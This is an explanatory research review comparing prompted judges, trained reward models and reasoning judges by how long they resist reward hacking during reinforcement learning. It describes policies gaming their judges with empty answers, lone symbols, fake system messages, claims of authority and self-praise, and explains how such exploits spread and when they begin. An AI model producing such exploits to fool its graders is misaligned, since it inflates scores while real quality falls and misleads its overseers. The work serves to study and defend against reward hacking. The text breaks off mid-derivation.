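# Which AI judges resist exploitation longest: prompted judges, trained reward models and reasoning judges compared

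## The kinds of judge and how their resistance is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known result, or by running code against tests. Most of what people ask of language models, such as writing a good cover letter, can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model to score the answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is called the judge.

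Judges make mistakes, and an answer that scores well by mistake earns as much reward as one that deserves its score. Over many rounds of training, the policy can drift towards answers that the judge wrongly scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking or exploitation. Judges differ in how long they withstand it, and which kind withstands it longest depends on what one means by "kind" and "longest".

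### Why a model's score stands in for quality

The practice comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict which one they will prefer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this model replaces the reward function that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as a fixed part of the environment. For InstructGPT, whose methods carried over to ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it.

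The approach has since spread widely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among the fields where a language model now scores answers against a written rubric. Judges are used even in mathematics, where a rule could in principle check the answers, because rules can reject correct answers over their format. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared one such rule with a blind check by hand on 200 answers. The two agreed on 195, and in the other five the rule rejected a correct answer that the policy had failed to put in the expected box.

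Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever raises the score without making the answer better, such as length, flattery or self-praise. By their definition, reward hacking happens when the average bias term rises while average true quality stays level or falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge that adds the same constant to every answer's score still ranks the answers correctly, so picking answers by that score does no harm. Errors cause harm only when they favour some answers over others and the policy can produce the favoured ones.

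In ordinary training, nobody can observe a judge's bias separately from the quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias. They took a judge's ordinary score, added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the total. When the feature was self-praise, the total kept rising while the ordinary score fell or levelled off. The model also did worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. It scored 42.8 before this training, 47.4 after training on the ordinary score, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

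### Four choices behind every judge

The labels "prompted judge", "reward model" and "reasoning judge" can overlap because they describe different properties of a judge. A developer can prompt or train a model to reason, and can do either with or without showing it the right answer.

Judges differ in how they are trained. A prompted judge is a general language model that gets instructions to score or compare answers but no further training for the task. A fine-tuned judge has been trained further on examples of judgments and still replies in text. A scalar reward model produces a single number instead of text. Its developers add an output for that number and train the model on pairs of answers for which they know the preferred one. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that either a prompted general model or a trained classifier can score one answer at a time, so the form of a score isn't enough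 to identify the kind of judge.

Whether a judge reasons before scoring is a separate distinction from those above. The Qwen3 models can answer at once or write out their thinking first, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, built both sorts of judge from the same base models. The judges without reasoning learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to bring their scores closer to that model's. At the highest effort setting, the judge built from the 8-billion-parameter model writes about a thousand tokens (word fragments) before giving a single-digit score.

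Judges also differ in the form of their verdict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they output a number, a written critique with a number, or text alone, and separately by whether they score each answer by itself or pick the better of two. It finds an example of every combination. These categories can overlap. The judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues write an integer from 0 to 9, but the reward is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that puts 60% on 7, 30% on 8 and 10% on 9 gives a reward of 7.5.

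The verdicts of a judge that compares answers must be converted into rewards. In the same experiments, the judge compared every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward was its share of wins. Eight answers required 28 comparisons instead of the eight scores a scoring judge would give, and training took roughly six times as long.

The form of the verdict also affects how consistent a judge is. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether judges generalize across different preferences, includes a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the far larger Qwen3-235B, prompted to score a whole list of answers at once. Their accuracy on pairs of answers was almost the same, at 70.0% and 69.8%, but ranking consistency was 58% for the reward model and 16% for Qwen3-235B.

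The remaining choice is whether the judge is given a reference answer, which can matter more than any of the other choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their own judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. It was right 59.8% of the time without a reference, where guessing would score 50%, and 91.6% of the time with one. Lyu and colleagues gave a reference to all seven judges in their experiments, while Liu, Yu and colleagues gave none to theirs. So if a judge from one set of experiments resists exploitation longer than a judge from the other, we can't attribute the difference to training or reasoning alone.

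The table gives an example of each main combination. The number in a model's name, such as 8B, is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Trained to judge? | Reasons first? | Output | Sees reference? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | yes, on preferences | no | one number | no | *RMGAP* |
| Qwen3-8B as released, thinking off | no | no | score in text | no | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
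| Qwen3-8B as released, thinking on | no | yes | score in text | no | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | yes | no | score in text | no | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned with reasoning | yes | yes | score in text | no | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare | yes | yes | better of two | no | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thinking off | no | no | right or wrong | yes | Lyu and colleagues |
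| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | no | yes | right or wrong | yes | Lyu and colleagues |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | yes | no | right or wrong | yes | Lyu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | yes | yes | right or wrong | yes | Lyu and colleagues |

Scalar reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

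P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), or about 0.73. Training, as Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, set it out, minimizes the average of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) over the human comparisons. If the model gives 2 to the answer that people preferred and 1 to the other, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores back towards the right order. The same human comparisons can also train a reasoning judge: it writes out its thinking, names a winner, and earns a reward of 1 if people chose that answer too.

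The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a 5 from one reward model can't be compared directly with a 5 from another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they compared the models.

### Two ways to put pressure on a judge

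A flaw in a judge does no damage until something selects for it. The simplest way to select is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and only the top one survives. The model's weights stay as they were, but the surviving answers follow a different distribution from the one the model started with. KL divergence measures how different. It is the average, over answers from the new policy, of

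ln (probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy)

and its unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the distance is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. A typical selected answer is roughly six times as likely to come from best-of-16 as from a single draw. The distance grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers per prompt and reached about 10 nats.

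Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. However many samples one draws, best-of-n can at most make the model always give the good answer, which puts it ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula already gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit. It is close to the true value when every answer is so improbable that the n samples rarely include the same one twice, which is generally true of long free-form text.

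Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The recent experiments mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge scores them 9, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3. GRPO subtracts the mean, 5, from each score and divides the result by the sample standard deviation, 2. This gives the answers advantages of +2, +0.5, +0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The update makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the last two less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go.

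The first answer would receive +2 for its 9 even if it were an empty reply with a compliment to the grader attached. Each score matters only relative to its group's average. If a judge gave all eight answers a 9, the policy would learn nothing from them. An exploit that scores only 6 is still reinforced if its group averages 4.

Many judges only accept or reject answers. For those, Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of an accepted answer in a group of eight as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. An accepted answer's advantage is +2.47 if it is the only one accepted and +0.94 if it is one of four.

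After each update, the slightly changed policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Lyu and colleagues ran 300 steps, and Liu, Yu and colleagues ran up to 1,200. Repeated updates can take a habit from one answer in a hundred to most of the policy's answers, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers the original model wrote. Developers sometimes add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point, but both teams left it out by default.

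### What "longest" can mean

All but one of the measures of resistance come from observing a training run. Experimenters track true quality during the run with a gold standard, which can be human labels, an answer checker or a stronger judge, but is never used as a reward. In a typical run against a flawed judge, quality measured by the gold standard rises, peaks and then falls, while the judge's own score keeps rising. The peak true quality is the measure closest to what a developer wants from training, because it is the quality of the best policy the developer could have got by training against that judge and stopping at the right moment.

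Onset is the training step at which exploitation begins. Every 10 steps, Lyu and colleagues collected 200 answers from the policy and measured the share that matched a known exploit pattern, were wrong by the gold standard and still passed the judge. They define onset as the first of two consecutive checks at which that share is at least five percentage points above its level before training. Wang and colleagues require both a wide enough gap between the biased and clean scores and a large enough share of high-scoring answers with the biased feature. They ran this test with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. For one bias, a preference for a certain layout, the most common onset was step 301, but the 12 results ranged from 301 to 443, so different thresholds could easily reverse the order of two judges whose onsets are a hundred steps apart.

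If a run ends after 300 steps with no onset, the experiment also can't show whether onset would have come later or not at all. In some runs by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the decisive change in the policy's behaviour came only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The amount of training in a step varies too, depending on the learning rate and the number of answers in each update (256 for Lyu and colleagues).

Onset in KL avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how far the policy had moved from its start when quality began to fall. Gao and colleagues report the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks. They warn against applying this number from one optimization method to another, though, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain or the same damage. If a reward model fails at a higher KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, the difference does not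 mean that it has become more resistant.

The plateau is the level at which exploitation settles late in training, and it shows how deeply the policy ends up fooling the judge. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. Lyu and colleagues measured it by submitting the same worthless reply to 471 maths problems and counting the acceptances. Measuring the FPR takes little compute because it needs no training run, but it only describes the judge before any policy trains against it.

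These measures need not agree. Suppose the same policy trains for 600 steps against each of two judges, with the following invented results.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| FPR before training | 8% | 3% |
| Onset in steps | 120 | 300 |
| Onset in KL | 9 nats | 6 nats |
| Peak true quality (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Plateau (share of answers that are exploits) | 15% | 90% |

In this example, B lasts two and a half times as long as A in steps, but A lasts longer in KL. This can happen if B gives many answers the same score and so moves the policy slowly. A claim that one judge lasts longer therefore needs to name the measure. A also takes the policy to a higher peak in true quality, and 15% of its policy's final answers are exploits, compared with nearly all of B's. B is the better choice for a run of 200 steps in which no exploits can be tolerated. A is the better choice for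 someone who can track true quality and stop at the peak, and also for someone who can't track it and will train to the end.

### The gold standard can fail too

All of these numbers depend on knowing which answers are bad, and each experiment gets that knowledge from a different source. Lyu and colleagues have the most reliable one, a rule that compares integers, but it works only because their problems have integer answers. Wang and colleagues use their judge's score before the bonus is added. They call this score an operational reference, and by "unbiased" they mean only that they added no bias of their own. Gao and colleagues use a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human raters. Their results show how smaller reward models diverge from that model under optimization pressure, but don't measure how closely it matches human judgment.

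A stronger judge is a convenient gold standard where no rule exists, but a policy can learn to fool it too, as happened to gpt-oss-120b in experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues. If the judge and the gold standard share a blind spot, answers that exploit it raise both scores, and the study doesn't detect when exploitation begins. The danger is greatest when the judge learned from the gold standard's verdicts, since it may have learned the same blind spots. Such a judge can appear to resist exploitation only because the gold standard misses the same flaws. Wahi recommends treating true quality as an idealization and asks researchers to state what the independent check in each study actually measures.

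## How a policy comes to exploit a judge during training

Exploitation starts when the policy happens to write a bad answer and the judge wrongly rewards it. The next update makes answers of that kind slightly more likely, so the policy writes more of them, and the judge rewards those too.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a policy exploiting its judge by accident. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a prompted judge to compare each answer with a reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy gave the same short phrase 94% of the time, which introduced a line of reasoning but contained none. The judge accepted about 90% of the trained policy's replies.

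### From a chance answer to a habit

A policy earns rewards only for answers it writes. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats answering a prompt as a choice among a few kinds of answer, and shows that a kind that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Real language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but an answer can be so rare that it never appears in a training run.

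Once the policy produces an exploit, it spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. GRPO rewards each answer relative to its group, so kinds of answer with above-average reward spread and the others die out. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection. Suppose a judge accepts a certain kind of empty answer 60% of the time. If only 21% of the policy's answers normally pass, the empty answer does far better than average and will spread. If 64% pass, it does slightly worse and will tend to disappear.

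An exploit spreads slowly at first. If p is the exploit's share of all answers, the equation of Rad and colleagues gives

dp/dt = η a p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and a is the gap between the exploit's average advantage and that of the other answers. While p is small, growth depends on its square. One factor of p is there because a rare answer seldom appears among the samples, and the other because a given adjustment to the model changes a small probability by only a small amount. For the same a, an exploit that starts at 0.3% of answers needs more than ten times as long to take over as one that starts at 4%. Under ordinary compound growth it would need only about twice as long. The equation leaves out a lot, since a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, but it fits the way a run can look healthy for a long time and then suddenly collapse.

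In Rad and colleagues' model, a judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones always leads the policy to right answers eventually, and its mistakes only slow training. This result depends on the assumption that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but real judges accept some wrong answers more often than others. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 98.7% on a small policy's ordinary maths answers. Yet it also accepts an answer consisting only of one particular symbol on 69% of problems. It accepts right answers more often than that, but the policy seldom finds them on hard problems, whereas it can write the symbol in reply to any problem.

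### Propensity times false-positive rate

This account suggests that one could predict an exploit before training from two numbers: how often the policy writes it and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call their product exposure:

exposure = propensity × FPR

Each of their training steps used 256 answers, so multiplying this product by 256 gives the expected number of rewards per step for the exploit at the start of training. They call this number exposure too. An exploit that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards a step. One that the policy produces 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. An audit of the judge alone would rank the 90% flaw as worse, but exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the 60% flaw first.

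The test used 14 kinds of empty answer that earlier work had found to fool judges. These include single symbols, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct, text made to look like a system message, and opening lines that introduce reasoning but have none after them. None of them contains real mathematical work, so simple rules can recognize them. Two people labelled 150 responses without seeing the rules' output, and the rules classified all 150 correctly.

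Lyu and colleagues' policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote only 19 such answers by itself in 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have given less than 0.03 rewards a step. They therefore taught the policy the exploits before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions with some replaced by empty answers. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They prepared three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that every kind appeared at each percentage once. A judge's FPRs stayed the same across versions while the propensities changed, so the researchers could test whether propensity itself makes a difference.

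They then trained these policies for 300 steps in each run, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges with the three versions of the policy and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine more used the other three judges, on hard problems only, to test whether the findings carried over. The last three were controls that used a policy given the same fine-tuning without any empty answers.

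The policy came to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit had the highest FPR in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five runs it had neither.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each number separates exploits that took hold from those that did not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that took hold scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, and guessing gives 0.5.

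| Predictor | AUC on the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | 0.379 |

FPR alone does nearly as well as exposure, probably because the judges reject many of these answers, and a policy can't exploit an answer that never passes. Exposure helps most in choosing among the remaining flaws. Oddly, judges with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse, but this result comes from only four judges. One of them is a fine-tuned verifier that was more accurate than its base model but was exploited more often.

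Exposure also says roughly when exploitation will begin. For the 12 first exploits, the fit is

onset step ≈ 281 / x^1.03

where x is the expected number of rewards per step. Doubling x roughly halves the time to onset. For the two examples above, the formula gives step 43 for the 60% flaw and step 411 for the 90% flaw, well after a 300-step run has ended. The equation of Rad and colleagues leads one to expect this, because when growth depends on the square of an exploit's share, the time it needs is inversely proportional to its starting share. Lyu and colleagues compared exposure with a clock based on ordinary compound growth, and exposure tracked the onsets more closely (a rank correlation of 0.84 in size, against 0.73).

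In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 rewards a step took hold. Of the 13 seeded runs on hard problems in which some exploit reached that level, 12 ended in exploitation. But 1.92 is only the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold in one small policy within 300 steps, and in later runs some exploits that had started below it also took over, so it is not a safe limit.

### Patches and later takeovers

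Lyu and colleagues went on to do ten more runs for which they wrote down in advance which exploit would come first and when.

Four of these runs simulate a developer patching a judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs with an added rule that rejected one kind of empty answer. In two of them, the rule blocked the answer with the highest FPR, but the policy had been exploiting a different answer, and that exploit still took hold first. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold first, and another replaced it. The patch delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one of these runs and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of the four runs, while FPR alone did so in none.

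Exposure predicted the wrong exploit in that run because it counts an exploit's rewards without comparing them with what competing answers earn. The exploit with the highest exposure was a fake system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary output, so the fake message had little advantage and never spread.

An obvious objection to the main runs is that empty answers had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the other six runs, Lyu and colleagues used only two kinds of empty answer, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one exploit while either FPR or propensity predicted the other. The table shows one run for each pair.

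| Judge | Kind of exploit | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | empty reasoning opener | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | claim with a missing proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
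| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | claim with a missing proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

The exploit with the higher exposure appeared first in all six runs. Every onset fell within the range Lyu and colleagues had predicted, but all were early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. So the formula for timing is less accurate than the rule for order.

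In the run against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the empty opener took hold ten steps after the lone symbol, and by step 300 it had replaced it. A second exploit also took hold in five other runs, and each time the newcomer had the higher FPR. The reason is that an exploit's advantage depends on what else is in its group. An answer that the judge accepts with probability FPR, in groups where it accepts a share q overall, has an average advantage of about

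(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

At the start of this run, q was about 0.21, which gave the symbol an advantage of about 1.2 and the opener a higher one of about 1.6. But the policy wrote the symbol nearly four times as often, and the symbol became common first. Once symbols fill most groups, q approaches 0.69. The symbol's advantage is then close to zero because most of the answers it is compared with are also symbols, while the opener's is still about 0.4.

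A new exploit can take over only if the policy is still using it by then. In the run where the claim of authority took hold, the false positive rate was 90% for the claim with a missing proof and 61% for the claim of authority, so the missing-proof exploit could have taken over later. But the policy had stopped using it by that point, and the claim of authority remained dominant. Exposure before training therefore predicts the onset of exploitation, while the plateau depends more on which highly accepted exploits the policy is still using.

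### Why hard problems led to exploitation

Every case of exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. The 24 runs with the first four judges form 12 pairs that differ only in the set of problems. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some exploits on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but still did not lead to exploitation.

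The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems. Early in training they accepted 14.7% of the empty answers on both sets. What differed was the size of the advantage that came with each acceptance, √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which shrinks as the judge accepts a larger share q of the group. Typical values early in training were q = 0.21 on hard problems and q = 0.64 on easy ones:

√(7 × 0.79 / (8 × 0.21)) ≈ 1.81

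√(7 × 0.36 / (8 × 0.64)) ≈ 0.70

So each accepted exploit counts for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. When the policy is failing at a problem, an empty answer that passes is often the only rewarded answer in its group, but when the policy is mostly succeeding, many other answers are rewarded too.

Most of the gap between hard and easy problems comes from subtracting the group's mean, which leaves an accepted answer with 0.79 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones, a ratio of 2.2. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this weight as 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. For the hard problems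 (q = 0.21) and the easy ones (q = 0.64), the weights are 2.5 and 2.1, too close together to explain much of the gap. Lyu and colleagues reach similar figures for Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, so switching to it would remove only a small part of the effect.

When Lyu and colleagues scored exploits by propensity times average advantage, the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because the new score ranks harmless exploits on easy problems lower.

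This evidence has two gaps. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two sources, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that varied, although the difference in acceptance also appears within one source alone. Neither set included problems that the policy had solved in three or four of eight attempts, so we don't know at what difficulty exploitation stops.

### Flaws planted in the judge

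The biggest weakness of these experiments is that Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy its exploits. The three control runs showed no exploitation. The researchers also trained an untaught policy against a judge that the taught policies had exploited in every run on hard problems. The untaught policy wrote 5 empty answers in 76,800 and never exploited the judge. The effect of the dose is less certain than the other results. In the runs with the first four judges, none of the 112 combinations of run and exploit at the 0.3% dose led to exploitation, compared with two at 1.2% and seven at 4%, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056). The 12 exploited runs all started from three policies, so they are less independent than they look. They all concern one small policy, maths problems with integer answers, and kinds of exploit that the researchers already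 knew to look for.

The collapse Zhao and colleagues saw shows that teaching isn't always necessary. Their policy was larger, started without instruction tuning, and was trained on different questions. Any of these differences could have made empty openers more common at the start, and we can't tell from one run which did.

Wang and colleagues worked from the opposite side. They left the policy alone and planted the flaw in the judge, as they did with the bonus for self-praise. They planted four preferences one at a time (for particular words, a fixed layout, warm closing phrases, and self-praise) on two sets of tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench). The policy was always Qwen3-4B, the judge was always Qwen3.5-27B, and the bonus was 0.5 in all the main runs. In two of the eight combinations the policy never exploited the bonus. The other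 six had very different onsets:

| Planted preference | Tasks | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Fixed layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | step 478 |

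Exploitation took seven times as long to begin in the slowest case as in the fastest, although the judge was the same and the flaw added the same bonus to the score. Wang and colleagues explain this with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a feature appearing in good answers divided by its odds in bad ones, measured over the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers praise themselves (odds of 0.25) and 33% of bad ones do (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5. A feature that is more common in good answers spreads as the policy learns to produce such answers, even before the bonus has had much effect. The ordinary part of the score slows the spread of a feature found mostly in bad answers.

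Six runs are weak evidence for this explanation, and some of the figures don't fit it. Wang and colleagues repeated the layout run and the HealthBench run on particular words with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated the odds ratios over the first 30 steps as well as the first 60. The layout had the higher odds ratio in five of the six comparisons, so the policy should have exploited it sooner, but it did so more than 180 steps later every time. The layout may be hard to write. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. For the two combinations that never led to exploitation, they suspect, but did not test, that the policy hardly ever wrote warm closings in instruction-following tasks or rigid layouts in medical answers, which would also be low propensity.

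A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words (47% earlier) and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout (17% earlier).

Policies began exploiting self-praise last on both sets of tasks, but it did the most damage. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained without a planted flaw scored 33.3. The policies that had exploited particular words or the layout scored 27.3, and the one that had exploited self-praise scored 23.7.

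These runs fill part of the gap that Lyu and colleagues left. Qwen3-4B's ordinary answers already sometimes use certain words or end on a friendly note, so it didn't have to be taught to do either. Almost any policy can find a flaw that rewards small features of style like these, but it may take a long time to find one that rewards empty answers, because it must first write an empty answer.

### Resistance belongs to a judge and a policy together

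If when exploitation begins depends on what the policy writes, it can't be predicted from the judge alone. Lyu and colleagues trained three versions of their policy on hard problems against the same judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and only one came to exploit it. The judge had the same flaws each time, but the versions differed in how often they wrote answers that it wrongly accepted.

Which of two judges is exploited first can even depend on the policy. Suppose one judge accepts lone symbols 60% of the time and empty openers 5% of the time, and another does the reverse. A policy that writes symbols in 4% of its answers and openers in 0.5% would earn about 6 rewards a step for symbols from the first judge, and by the formula above would begin to exploit it around step 43. Neither exploit would earn even one reward a step from the second judge, and a 300-step run would probably end without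 exploitation. If the policy instead wrote openers in 4% of its answers and symbols in 0.5%, the second judge would be exploited first. A comparison between kinds of judge is therefore fair only if both score the same starting policy on the same prompts, and even then the result may not hold for a policy with different tendencies.

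## Trained reward models and the point where true quality falls

Researchers had often seen true quality fall while a reward model's score kept rising, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure the fall carefully. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured it by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Their main experiments kept the starting policy the same and changed only the judge, so the results compare judges fairly, at least for that policy.

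### How a reward model learns and where it errs

Developers train a scalar reward model on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The slope of this loss has size 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.73 for Δ = −1, 0.27 for Δ = 1 and less than 0.01 for Δ = 5. A pair therefore changes the model most when the model scores the rejected answer higher, and hardly at all once it scores the preferred answer much higher.

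The loss doesn't limit the scores of answers outside the training pairs. A reward model can fit the pairs using any feature that separates the better answers from the worse ones, and it then applies that feature to every other answer. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answer is better in every training pair, a reward model can fit the data perfectly by scoring answers on length. It will then give its highest scores to answers far longer than any it trained on, where extra length no longer helps. Optimization pushes the policy towards these answers, and as the policy writes more of them, its scores reflect true quality less.

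Random noise does less harm. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. When selection raises the score by one point, the expected rise in true quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of every gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. They expect that answers unlike the training data cause most of the fall, but they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately.

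### A large reward model in place of people

The gold-standard model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and the reward models that served as judges had between 3 million and 3 billion. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the judges trained on 90,000 of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper that uses the same design, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the judges to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

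One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter judge, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the judge and 0.48 with the gold model. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the judge and −0.34 with the gold model. At 30,000 samples, the selected answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too. Scores for a single prompt fluctuate, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

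*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. The paper instead compares the full distributions of the two models' scores.

### The two curves and their peaks

KL behaves like the square of a distance, so Gao and colleagues plot true quality against its square root, d = √KL. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A peak at twice the d therefore comes after about twice as much training.

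With the starting policy at zero, the gain in true quality follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

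The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, and so

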